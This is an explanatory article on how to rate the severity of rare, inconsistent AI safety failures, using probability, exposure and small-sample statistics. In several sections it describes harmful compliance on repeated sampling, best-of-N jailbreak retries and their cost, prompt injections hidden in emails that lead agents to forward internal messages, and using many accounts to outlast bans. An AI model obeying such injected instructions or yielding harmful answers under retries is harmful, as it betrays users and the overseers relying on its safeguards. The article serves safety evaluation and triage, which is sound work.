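# How to rate the severity of rare, inconsistent AI failures when a model serves millions of queries

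## What an inconsistent failure is and what a severity rating measures

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are trained to refuse requests for harmful help. But a model can refuse a request many times and then comply when someone sends exactly the same words again. Testers report these inconsistent failures to the companies that run the models, and the companies have to decide how serious each one is and which to fix first.

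*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four small open models on 876 harmful requests, sending each request 20 times while varying the random seed and one sampling setting. One request, for a copyrighted passage, drew ten refusals, seven partial answers with caveats and three full answers. Failures can be much rarer than that. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on 313 plainly worded harmful questions, such as how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the questions when it answered each one once at its most predictable setting. After 10,000 randomly sampled answers per question, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

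### Why the same prompt gives different answers

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, and T is the temperature. A higher temperature spreads the probabilities out, and a lower one concentrates them on the top-scoring token. The software draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process for the next token.

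In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) describe a toy case in which a customer-service system chooses among four next tokens, the least likely of which denies the customer's request. The model's scores for the tokens stay the same, but the probability of that token is about 0.1% at a temperature of 0.5, 1.9% at 1, and 7.9% at 2. Each token depends on the ones before it, so one unlikely token early on can turn a refusal into an answer.

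The formula never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. Many systems cut off the least likely tokens before drawing one, but without such a cut-off, any text has some chance of appearing, including a full answer to a harmful request. Knowing that a model *can* produce a harmful output is therefore of little use without knowing how likely it is to do so.

A higher temperature makes answers more varied, but not necessarily more harmful. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen found that the share of requests whose label changed across five runs rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1. But full compliance was lowest (3.0%) at the highest temperature, perhaps because the text became too incoherent to be useful. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, found a similar pattern in GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI,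 whose estimated failure rate fell from about 8% to about 3% as the temperature rose from 0 to 0.8.

Answers often vary even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the top-scoring token. Larsen compared five answers to each request at that setting and found all five identical for 73.4% of requests with Llama 3.1 8B, but for only 17.6% with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. This happens because computers round as they add, so the order of the additions can change the last digits of a token's score, and when two tokens are nearly tied, that can change which one scores highest. Willison (2025) relays an analysis by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab that attributes most of the variation to server load, since a server processes requests in batches whose size depends on how busy it is. *Same Request, Different Answer*, a 2026 paper on caching in model serving, adds that reusing stored work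 from an earlier prompt also changes how a server carries out the computation.

Some models do not let a tester reduce the randomness of their outputs. According to *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), Microsoft's documentation lists temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, as unsupported for OpenAI's reasoning models, while DeepSeek's reasoning model accepts the setting but ignores it. A tester who sees the same refusal twice has therefore learned little about the responses the next thousand customers will get.

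### Describing how often a model fails

*Harmful compliance* is an output in which a model does what a harmful request asks instead of refusing. A *finding* is a reported way in which a model misbehaves, usually a prompt or a situation together with at least one bad output. The *failure probability* is the chance that one sampled output to a given prompt shows the bad behaviour. Angell and colleagues call it "query-risk" and write it as

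P[h(x; c) = 1]

where c is the prompt, x is an output drawn from the model, and h is the *judge*: the person or model that labels each output as harmful or not.

What the judge counts as a failure can greatly change the measured failure rate. Broadwater compared GPT-OSS 20B with Gemma 3N E4B, a small Google model, on 90 prompts with 100 answers to each at temperature zero. When only harmful outputs counted as failures, Gemma failed 5.4% of the time and GPT-OSS 1.3%. When Broadwater also counted answers that merely failed to refuse, the rates rose to 19.5% and 1.7%. Counting gibberish as well left Gemma at 19.5% and raised GPT-OSS to 7.8%. Gemma's measured failure rate was therefore about four, eleven or two and a half times that of GPT-OSS, depending on the definition.

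Some of a model's apparent inconsistency comes from the judge that labels its answers. In Larsen's data, 154 requests to Qwen 2.5 7B each produced five identical answers at temperature zero, but for nine of those requests the judge, itself a language model, gave the identical answers different labels.

An *attack success rate* is the share of attempts, or of harmful prompts, that produce a harmful output. The two versions can lie far apart. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, define the version that counts prompts: a prompt scores as a success if any of up to K attempts gets past the judge. For independent attempts that each succeed with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

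1 − (1 − p)^K

When p is 1%, the chance of at least one failure is 1% in one attempt and about 60% in 90 attempts, though the model is no more likely to fail on any single attempt. Nguyen and colleagues also gave Llama 2-7B each of 50 harmful requests 100 times in identical wording. The attack success rate was 100% with a judge that only looked for stock refusal phrases, and 50% with a language model that also scored how specific and convincing each answer was. Even at 100%, the model could have refused most of the time, because a request counted as a successful attack if just one of its 100 answers contained no listed phrase.

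Neither that experiment nor the requests that Larsen and Angell and colleagues used needed a *jailbreak*, a prompting method that gets round a model's safeguards. The testers just repeated their requests. A jailbreak can raise a request's failure probability, sometimes close to certainty, but if it works only some of the time, the same questions apply to the jailbreak.

### Severity, frequency and risk

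*Severity* is how bad the consequences are if the failure happens. *Exposure* is the number of queries in a period that could trigger the failure, which may be a tiny part of a model's total traffic. *Risk*, as defined in Article 3 of the EU's AI Act, combines how probable harm is with how severe it would be. A bad output usually causes harm only after somebody believes it or acts on it.

Suppose a chatbot insults the user in one of every 100 replies to angry messages, and states a lethal drug dose in one of every 100,000 replies to questions about dosage. The insult is a thousand times more probable per reply, but the wrong dose is far more severe. How often anyone receives the wrong dose also depends on exposure, which here is the number of dosage questions users ask. A service that receives a million dosage questions a month would give about ten people a month a lethal figure, while a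 service that receives a thousand would do so about once in eight years. The severity and failure probability are the same in both services, but the risk is a thousand times higher in the first.

Software security already has a convention for this. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System rates software flaws from 0 to 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database's *Vulnerability Metrics* page states that the system "is not a measure of risk". The database scores only a flaw's innate characteristics, but provides a calculator for people who also want to assess current threats and the effect on a particular organisation.

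Ratings for AI failures do not always separate severity from likelihood. In 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. It scores how far a technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how little effort a working attack takes, and how easily an attacker could come across the technique. The last two bear more on likelihood than on consequences. A severity rating on such a scale already includes some of the likelihood, so multiplying it by an estimate of frequency may count that part twice.

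### The dispute over rarity

An attacker may need the model to fail reliably, which is one argument for rating unlikely failures as less severe. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, whose team tests the safeguards of leading AI companies, distinguishes between a model that said something toxic once and a "recipe" that keeps producing accurate harmful information through a process of many steps. Reliability matters more in the second case. If an attack needs ten answers in a row and the model gives each one half the time, the whole attack succeeds about once in a thousand tries.

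That calculation overstates the defence that unreliability provides, because an attacker who can see which answers failed will repeat only those queries and needs about 20 in all. The argument from unreliability is stronger when the failures are confident but wrong technical advice, which is harder to spot than a refusal. Anthropic's draft lowers the score for capability when only some of a technique's outputs work and it takes an expert to tell which.

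Another reason to discount rare failures is that they are hard to verify. If an engineer runs a reported prompt five times and the model refuses each time, the engineer cannot easily tell whether the failure is rare or the report is mistaken. Five more refusals after a repair would be equally weak evidence that the repair worked. For one class of attack on its AI agents, OpenAI (2026) accepts a report only if the attack can be reproduced at least half the time.

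Sorting reports, which security teams call triage, also takes work. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) describes how human analysts check each report of a software flaw, assess its impact and remove duplicates. AI tools now make it easy to write a report that looks professional, so the hard part has become finding out whether the flaw is real. Sampling makes the problem worse for language models, because a tester who keeps resampling can get a bad output from a great many prompts. A company that treated every such output as urgent would have no way to rank them.

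The opposing argument is that even rare failures recur when query volume is high. Angell and colleagues point out that people query language models billions of times a day, and that a failure with a probability of one in a million occurs about once a day on average if a million queries a day can trigger it, even if nobody is trying to cause it. Broadwater reasons in the same way from reliability engineering, which estimates how often components break in service, and treats each answer as a trial that may fail. On this view, a failure looks inconsistent because its rate is low, and one that an engineer cannot reproduce in an afternoon may recur every week among customers. Nguyen and colleagues add that a refusal may reflect "probabilistic suppression rather than robust exclusion", meaning that the model can still give the harmful answer but does so less often.

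The argument from volume is weak when few queries could trigger the failure. A one-in-a-million failure won't cause a thousand incidents a day across a billion queries if only a handful of those queries resemble the prompt in the report. A count of incidents also doesn't measure how bad each one is. Under Anthropic's draft, severity can rise when a technique is easier to reproduce, but a sufficiently dangerous output can also receive a higher rating even if the technique behind it is "narrow or unreliable".

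Much of the disagreement comes from assuming different users. Rating a failure as less severe because it is unreliable makes sense for a deliberate attacker who needs many correct answers and cannot easily check them. That approach is poorly suited to the dosage question, since the person may ask only once and has no reason to doubt the reply. Relevant evidence comes from probability theory, small-sample statistics, experiments that repeat requests thousands of times, and methods for estimating and forecasting rare failures. Companies have also measured failures in products already in use, and both companies and standards bodies have written rules for rating them.

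## From one query's failure probability to expected incidents

If N queries a day could trigger a failure, and the model fails on each of them with probability p, the expected number of incidents per day is

E = N × p

If p is 1 in 1,000 and the exposure, N, is 2 million queries a day, the model produces 2,000 bad outputs a day on average. Yet an engineer who tried one of those queries ten times would have a 99% chance of seeing no bad output.

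When queries have different failure probabilities, p in the formula is their average. The formula gives the correct expected count even if failures are linked, because expected values add up. Broadwater, who uses it to turn test results into estimates for deployed products, calls it a first-order approximation that assumes independent queries. Independence affects how far the actual count varies from the average. With independent failures, the daily total in the example would lie between about 1,910 and 2,090 on 19 days out of 20. If failures came in bursts, for example because of a fault on a group of servers, there could be many quiet days and a few with very many failures, with the same average.

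### The chance of at least one incident

The formula for repeated attempts also gives the chance of at least one failure among N independent queries:

1 − (1 − p)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−Np)

The approximation works well when p is small. It comes from the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of exactly k incidents when the average is λ = Np:

P(k) = e^(−λ) λ^k / k!

Setting k to zero gives e^(−λ), the chance of no incidents.

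The expected number of harmful outputs is different from the chance of at least one. Angell and colleagues equate the two in their example, where each query has a one-in-a-million chance of failure (p) and the model serves a million queries a day (N). They write that 1 − (1 − p)^N is approximately Np, which is 1. Np is the expected number, but the chance of at least one harmful output is only about 63%. About 37% of days would pass without an incident, another 37% would have exactly one, and the remaining 26% would have two or more.

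Np, the expected number of incidents, closely approximates the chance of at least one incident only when Np is small. When Np is 0.1, the chance is 9.5%. When Np is 3, the chance is already 95%, and it barely rises after that. A repair that cut incidents from 2,000 a day to 20 would leave the chance of at least one at practically 100%, so a company that tracked only that chance would see no improvement.

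### Counting only the queries that could fail

Suppose the same failure, with the same probability of 1 in 1,000, occurs only when somebody asks about combining two particular medicines, and that 200 people a day ask this. The expected number of incidents falls from 2,000 a day to 0.2, or an average of one every five days. The chance of at least one on a given day is 18%. Multiplying p by the service's total traffic of 2 million queries a day would overstate the incidents by a factor of 10,000, because only 200 of those queries are about the two medicines.

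The failure rate has to be multiplied by the number of queries of the kind it was measured on. Broadwater's rate of 1.3% harmful outputs for GPT-OSS 20B comes from test prompts in eighteen categories of risk, so it applies only to risky queries. If one in a hundred of a product's queries resembled the test prompts and the rest were harmless, the model would produce about 13 harmful outputs per 100,000 queries.

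Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much smaller exposure can be than total traffic. Fable 5 has safeguards that pass queries on some sensitive topics to an older model. They trigger in under 5% of sessions on average, even though Anthropic tuned them cautiously and they catch some harmless requests. Safeguards also miss some queries on these topics, so 5% is not a firm upper limit, but a single failure within one of the topics probably has a much smaller exposure.

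Exposure can also grow. A prompt that one tester found may go from a handful of uses to many thousands after somebody posts it online. An estimate based on last month's traffic would not include this growth.

The average failure probability is just as easy to get wrong, because a report usually describes only one wording of a request. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite harmful questions 25 times each, without trying to trick the target. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Microsoft's Phi-4 would answer harmfully less than once in a million tries with the original wording, but 19% of the time with one of the rewrites. If users were equally likely to choose any of the 25 rewrites, that one alone would raise the average to at least about 0.8%. Multiplying the exposure by the original wording's failure probability would then underestimate the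 expected incidents by a factor of thousands.

### Two models with the same average failure rate

Suppose Model A has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on any given prompt, while Model B always fails on one prompt in 1,000 and never fails on the others. Both have an average failure probability of 1 in 1,000. If 2 million people each ask one question, spread evenly over the prompts, either model will produce about 2,000 incidents.

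Suppose a user reports one of those incidents, and an engineer reruns the prompt five times. Model B fails all five times, so the engineer confirms the report. Model A has a 99.5% chance of giving five fine answers, in which case the engineer closes the report. For one class of attack on its agents, OpenAI accepts only findings it can reproduce at least half the time. A company that applied this rule here would accept the reports about B and reject nearly all of those about A, though both models harm the same number of people.

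There are still good reasons to fix model B's failure first. The engineer knows which prompt triggers it, and one repair could prevent all 2,000 incidents. The prompt is also dangerous if it leaks, because it works for anyone who copies it. But these reasons concern how easily people can repair or abuse the failure, and they don't make model A any safer for someone who asks once.

Retries separate the two models much further:

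| Tries per prompt | Model A: prompts with at least one failure | Model B: prompts with at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 0.1% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 0.1% |

An attacker who wants one particular harmful answer can get it from model A by trying enough times, but has a 99.9% chance of never getting it from model B.

An attacker who would settle for any harmful answer is better off trying different prompts on model B. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the term *aggregate risk* for the chance of at least one failure when a model answers each of n queries once:

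1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If the attacker sends 1,000 different prompts once each, and one of them is the prompt on which model B always fails, the aggregate risk is 100% for B and 63% for A. The expected number of incidents is one for both.

Real models usually lie between the two. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) analysed repeated jailbreak attempts on several companies' models, using 159 harmful prompts. For any single prompt, the chance that every attempt fails shrank exponentially as the number of attempts grew, as the formula predicts. The average over all prompts usually shrank much more slowly, because a few prompts were so unlikely to succeed on any one attempt that they kept failing over a very large number of attempts. Meta's Llama 3 8B was an exception. The attack eventually worked on every prompt, which makes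 that model more like model A.

Anthropic's September 2026 safety report on Claude Fable 5.1 includes results that look more like model B. An automated attacker had 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios to get the model to follow instructions hidden in the material it was working on. With an extra safeguard switched on, 2.05% of attempts succeeded. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, the attacker should have succeeded at least once in about 39 of the 40, but it did so in only 18. An older model, Claude Opus 4.5, showed a similar pattern on a test by the security firm Gray Swan. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attackers got through 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63% of the time with 100. A uniform failure rate of 4.7% would have given 99% with 100 attempts.

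Because of this clustering, an average alone is not enough to calculate the effect of retries, which can even change which of two attacks succeeds more often. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, compared two attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. One randomly changes letters and capitals in the request, and the other uses a model trained to write text that defeats refusals. The random changes were less successful on the first try but had overtaken the trained model by the fifteenth. After 1,000 tries, they had worked on 93% of requests, against 75% for the trained model. A company that ranked the attacks by first-try success would have put the random changes second, even though they are more dangerous when attackers persist.

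### One question, many tries or a single chance

An ordinary user who asks once has probability p of getting a bad answer. Because ordinary users don't keep asking until they get one, the company can estimate expected incidents as N × p instead of using the retry formula. The risk still adds up for regular users. Someone who asks ten questions a week, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a dangerous answer, has about a 41% chance of getting at least one within a year.

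An adversary can keep trying. The number of tries needed for a chance q of at least one success is

k = ln(1 − q) / ln(1 − p)

rounded up. If p is 1%, 69 tries give a 50% chance and 299 give 95%. If p is 0.1%, the numbers are 693 and 2,995.

Repeated tries cost little. Broadwater's test queries used about 600 tokens of input and 300 of output. At Fable 5's launch prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 299 such queries would cost about $6, and 2,995 would cost about $63. Making a failure ten times rarer therefore makes it about ten times more expensive to obtain, which might deter a casual attacker but not a criminal group. Feng and colleagues point out that an attacker can also automate the tries and run them in parallel. They report that, for three combinations of attack and model, getting harmful answers to 95% of 159 requests took between 223 and 484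 tries per request.

Other attackers have only one chance at each victim. In a *prompt injection*, the attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or document that an AI agent will read while working for someone else. Anthropic gives the example of an email with hidden instructions to forward a month of internal messages. If the agent reads the email once, the attack succeeds with probability p, and the attacker may never learn whether it worked.

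An attack's unreliability does protect a single chosen victim. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 leading models. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At 0.5%, a victim whose agent met one such attack would escape 199 times out of 200. Across all 13 models, however, participants made 272,000 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times.

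An attacker who doesn't care who the victim is can make up for a low success rate by sending the same email to a thousand inboxes. If each agent that reads it has an independent 0.1% chance of obeying, the attacker can expect one success and has a 63% chance of at least one. The competition also rewarded attacks that left no trace in the agent's final reply. When such an attack succeeds, the victim has no reason to report it, and the attacker can try again.

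### When inconsistency makes a failure less harmful

When an attack needs several successes in a row, a model's unreliability is a strong defence only if the attacker cannot retry failed steps. With a chatbot, the attacker can usually retry a step by opening a new conversation and pasting in the answers obtained so far. Retrying is harder with an agent that acts in the world, because a failed step may set off an alarm or lock an account.

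An attack may also have to get past more than one safeguard. Anthropic describes one that inspects material before its agents act on it and another that blocks dangerous actions. If each let through one attack in 100, and their failures were independent, one attack in 10,000 would succeed. If attacks that got past one also tended to get past the other, the rate would be closer to one in 100. In Anthropic's browser tests, 2.64% of attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded without these safeguards, and none of 1,100 succeeded with both. This is encouraging, but it doesn't establish how independent the safeguards' failures are.

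Unreliability also protects people when the attacker cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. Suppose 1% of a model's answers to a dangerous technical question are correct, and the rest are wrong but sound confident. After 299 tries, the attacker has a 95% chance of getting at least one correct answer, but it is mixed in with nearly 300 wrong ones. An answer picked at random still has a 1% chance of being correct.

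How much this helps depends on how hard it is to check an answer. An attacker who wants computer code may be able to check it in seconds by running it. Checking a chemical procedure could require a laboratory and weeks of work, and could put the attacker in some danger. A failure rate of 1% is therefore much more reassuring for the chemistry than for the code. Comparing answers can also help the attacker, since correct answers tend to agree while wrong ones may differ.

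Companies can also detect repeated attempts and ban the account. Anthropic calls its tests with 200 attempts per scenario deliberately permissive, partly because real attackers who keep trying are more likely to get caught. If a provider bans an account after 20 tries, an attacker facing a failure probability of 1% has only an 18% chance of success before the ban. With 15 accounts, the chance rises to 95%, so the ban's effect depends on how hard accounts are to get. An attacker who sends all the queries at once may also get the answer before the ban takes effect.

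Bans don't stop an attacker who runs a downloaded model on a private computer, because no provider is monitoring it. They also don't help the 2,000 ordinary users a day who each ask one question and get a bad answer. If a company lowers a failure's severity rating because it can catch people who retry, it should lower the rating only for the part of the risk that comes from those people.

### When one incident is too many

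For most everyday failures, total harm grows roughly in proportion to the number of incidents. Two thousand insults are about twice as bad as one thousand, so the expected count is the right quantity to compare. The expected count is less useful when the first incident would do most of the damage, for example if an agent could destroy a hospital's records or a model could provide the missing step in making a weapon. In those cases, the quantity to compare is the probability of at least one incident. Jones and colleagues make this argument for high-stakes risks, where "even a single failure can be catastrophic".

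The chance of any incident in a year stays below 1% only if the expected number of incidents that year is below about 0.01. At 200 relevant queries a day, this limits the failure probability per query, p, to about 1 in 7 million, and at 2 million a day, to about 1 in 73 billion. No company can check such rates by rerunning a prompt, and even thousands of test runs without a failure would leave p very uncertain.

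Whether failures are independent also matters more here. If the email sent to a thousand inboxes has an independent 0.1% chance of working on each agent, there is a 63% chance that at least one agent obeys it. If instead one such email in a thousand works on every agent and the rest work on none, the expected number of victims is still one, but there is a 99.9% chance that no agent obeys and a 0.1% chance that all thousand do. If all the inboxes belong to one company, and a single compromised inbox would expose its most valuable secrets, independent failures are over 600 times more likely to cause disaster than a shared one. But if the company could cope with one compromised inbox and not with a thousand at once, the shared failure is the greater risk.

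Attackers also vary in skill, and a failure probability applies only to the kind of attack used to measure it. Willison (2026) was impressed by a system that had withstood 6,000 prompt injection attempts, and thinks that training models against these attacks makes the attacks much harder to carry out. Willison still advises against using such a system where a successful attack could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attack might get through.

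## What a limited number of test runs can show

A model can fail on a prompt even if no failure appears in testing. If a prompt fails an average of once in 1,000 tries, 300 runs will show no failure about 74% of the time. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a *confidence interval*, a range of failure probabilities calculated from the test result. The method used to calculate a 95% interval produces a range that contains the true probability in about 95% of tests.

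### Upper bounds from clean tests

If each run fails with probability p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure probability that n clean runs leave plausible:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a model completes *n* test runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure probability is about 3/*n*. This is called the *rule of three*, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean runs, the bound is about 1%. The approximation is good above about 30 runs. For ten clean runs it gives 30%, while the exact bound is 26%.

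The rule comes from medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) takes it from a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to published series of keyhole operations. No patient in any series had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel, but the upper bounds on the risk ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100 because some series were so small. Drug regulators also expect companies to use the rule for side effects that did not occur in any trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

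The upper bound is a worst case, so it is a poor estimate of the actual failure rate. If a company multiplied the 1% bound from 300 clean runs by 2 million queries a day, it would predict 20,000 incidents a day from a failure its testers have never seen. Ranking findings by their upper bounds would also put the least-tested ones first. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious bounds can backfire in later calculations, and recommends using everything already known about the event. For a language model, that could include how often it fails on similar prompts.

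### One failure in 20 runs

If one of 20 test runs fails, the observed failure rate is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 25%. If the true rate were 0.13%, a tester would have only a 2.5% chance of seeing one or more failures in 20 runs, and if it were 24.9%, the same chance of seeing one or none. At 2 million queries a day, the expected number of incidents could be anywhere from about 2,500 to 500,000 a day.

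That interval comes from the Clopper-Pearson method. Many published evaluations use a simpler formula:

r ± 1.96 √(r(1 − r)/n)

Here r is the observed failure rate. The formula assumes that r would follow a bell curve if somebody repeated the test many times, which is roughly true for large samples. With few runs or rare failures it can give absurd results:

| Method | No failures in 20 runs | One failure in 20 runs |
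|---|---|---|
| Bell-curve formula | 0% to 0% | −4.6% to 14.6% |
| Wilson | 0% to 16.1% | 0.9% to 23.6% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0% to 16.8% | 0.1% to 24.9% |
| Bayesian, all rates equally likely at first | 0.1% to 16.1% | 1.2% to 23.8% |

These intervals allow a 2.5% chance of error on each side, so for 20 clean runs their upper end is slightly higher than the exact 14% bound that the rule of three approximates.

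In *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) compared such methods on 80,000 simulated tests with known true rates. With 100 questions per test, the bell-curve formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. That figure averages over true rates from 0 to 100%, and the formula does much worse on rare failures. At a true failure rate of 1%, 100 runs produce no failures 37% of the time, and the formula then gives a zero-width interval that misses the true rate.

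Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian intervals because Clopper-Pearson intervals tend to be wider than necessary. For rare safety failures, though, the Bayesian version in the table has a drawback, because it starts by treating a failure probability of 90% as no less likely than one below 10%, which pulls its estimates upwards. After one failure in 20 runs, its interval excludes a rate of 1 in 1,000, even though that rate would cause 2,000 incidents a day at an exposure of 2 million.

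### Rerunning a report and checking a repair

Ten reruns of a prompt that fails 5% of the time will show no failure about 60% of the time. If engineers close every report they can't reproduce in ten tries, they will wrongly close most reports of such failures.

| True failure probability | Chance that ten reruns show no failure | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
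| 10% | 35% | 29 |
| 5% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 29,956 |

Small samples also make it harder for a company to reliably apply a minimum success rate for accepting reports. With ten reruns and a threshold of 50%, a prompt that works 40% of the time has a 37% chance of passing.

Checking a repair takes even more testing. If an engineer tries to repair the 5% failure and the repair does nothing, there is still a 60% chance that the next ten runs will be clean. Comparing small tests from before and after the repair helps only a little. If one run in 20 failed before and none in 20 failed afterwards, the Bayesian method gives a 76% probability that the failure rate fell at all, compared with 50% before any testing.

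Confirming that a repair brought the failure rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. If one of those runs fails, the upper bound on the rate rises to about 0.16%, and getting it back to 0.1% takes about 4,750 runs in total, with no further failures.

A repair must also bring the failure rate well below the target to have a good chance of passing. If the true rate is 0.05%, half the target, all 3,000 runs will be clean only 22% of the time. At 0.01%, they will all be clean 74% of the time. Requiring 3,000 clean runs will therefore reject many repairs that worked, though an engineer who required only ten would accept many that didn't.

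### Rates too low to confirm by testing

Bounding a failure probability at one in a million takes about 3 million runs without a failure. At Fable 5's launch prices, with queries as long as Broadwater's, those runs would cost about $63,000. A large company could afford to test for a few serious failures this way.

Test runs cannot practically confirm that the most severe failures are rare enough. For a service with 2 million relevant queries a day, confirming the limit of 1 in 73 billion calculated earlier would take about 220 billion runs without a failure and cost about $4.6 billion. The service would take 300 years to receive that many relevant queries. The company would also have to repeat the testing whenever it changed the model.

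Reliability engineers faced this problem long before language models. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* concludes that statistical testing cannot feasibly measure the very low failure rates that life-critical software requires. It also finds that models predicting how reliability improves as programmers remove faults still require excessive testing. The conclusion extends to fault-tolerant software, which runs several separately written versions on the assumption that they fail independently. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* similarly finds that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

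These limits apply to plain repeated runs. Other methods, such as importance sampling, can estimate lower rates with fewer runs, but they depend on further assumptions. For a catastrophic failure, a test that finds no failures is weak support for a low severity rating.

### Repeated runs of the same scenario

The rule of three assumes that every run is an independent test. This assumption matters for a result in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In auto mode, Anthropic's programming agent uses an automatic check, instead of the user's approval, to determine whether each action may go ahead. An outside firm, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, while 5.83% of attempts succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol running in a similar mode.

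For 720 clean runs, ten on each of 72 scenarios, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.42%. This is a fair bound on the average success rate across those scenarios, but it is too low for new scenarios of the same kind, because all ten runs of a scenario use the same trick. If each scenario either always works or never works, the nine repeats add no information, so the test amounts to 72 clean runs and the upper bound is about 4%.

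The truth probably lies in between. A standard approximation for the number of independent runs that a test is worth is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the total number of runs, m is the number of runs per scenario, and ρ measures how alike the results within a scenario are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With ρ at 0.5, the 720 runs are worth about 131, and the upper bound is about 2.3%.

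*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) proposed correcting for this clustering by adjusting the *standard error*, which measures how far an estimate typically is from the true value by chance. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes software for such calculations, the corrected standard error can be more than three times the usual one. With ten runs per scenario, it can be at most the square root of ten, or about 3.2, times as large.

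The correction doesn't help with the auto mode result. It is calculated from differences between outcomes, and there are none when every attempt fails, so the corrected standard error is also zero. Bowyer and colleagues found the correction unreliable for small tests in general. Of the methods they tried on clustered questions, only a Bayesian one that modelled the clusters was accurate at every sample size.

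The result is also weak evidence that the automatic check prevents prompt injection. Even with the check off, only 0.09% of attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded. If three models faced all 720 attempts, that was two successes in 2,160. At that rate, even if the check did nothing, there would be about a 14% chance that no attacks succeeded. Anthropic has stronger evidence from a different task, in which the check blocked 89% of dangerous commands, compared with 13.6% for paid human testers.

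A confidence interval does not cover kinds of attack that the test left out. The attackers had optimised the 72 scenarios against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that a later attack designed for this product succeeded in most of a small number of tries. The tested scenarios therefore did not represent what a determined attacker could do.

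During triage, repeating a reported prompt is the right way to estimate its failure probability. To estimate how often customers will meet the failure, or to check whether a repair works beyond the reported wording, running 300 different wordings once each is more informative than running one wording 300 times.

### Errors by the judge

Large tests need an automatic judge, and when failures are rare, most of what the judge flags may be harmless. Suppose one in 10,000 of a model's answers is harmful, and the judge catches every one but also flags one in 1,000 harmless answers. A million answers will contain about 100 harmful ones, and the judge will flag all of them, plus about 1,000 harmless ones. About ten of every eleven flagged answers are false alarms, and the measured failure rate is about eleven times the true rate.

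Doctors have the same problem when they screen for rare diseases. *The First Positive* considers a condition that affects one person in 250,000. If a test never gives a false alarm, everyone who tests positive has the condition. If it gives one false alarm per 13,000 healthy people, only 4.9% of those who test positive have it. If the test also missed a tenth of the real cases, that figure would fall only to 4.5%. For rare events, how much a positive result can be trusted depends mostly on the rate of false alarms.

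Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the expected attack success rate as

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Here α is the true rate, TPR (the true-positive rate) is the share of harmful outputs that the judge flags, and FPR (the false-positive rate) is the share of harmless outputs that it flags. Rearranging gives a correction:

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

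In the example above, the measured rate is 0.11%, and the correction reduces it to the true rate of 0.01%. But the correction requires a very accurate estimate of the false-positive rate. If the tester had estimated that rate at 0.11% instead of 0.1%, the corrected failure rate would be zero. To estimate the false-positive rate to within a tenth of its value, people would have to check roughly 400,000 harmless outputs.

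Having people read the 1,100 flagged outputs and discard the false alarms takes far less work. But it doesn't recover the harmful outputs that the judge missed, which are hard to find. If people read 3,000 unflagged outputs and found nothing harmful, up to 0.1% of the unflagged outputs could still be harmful, which is ten times the rate in the example.

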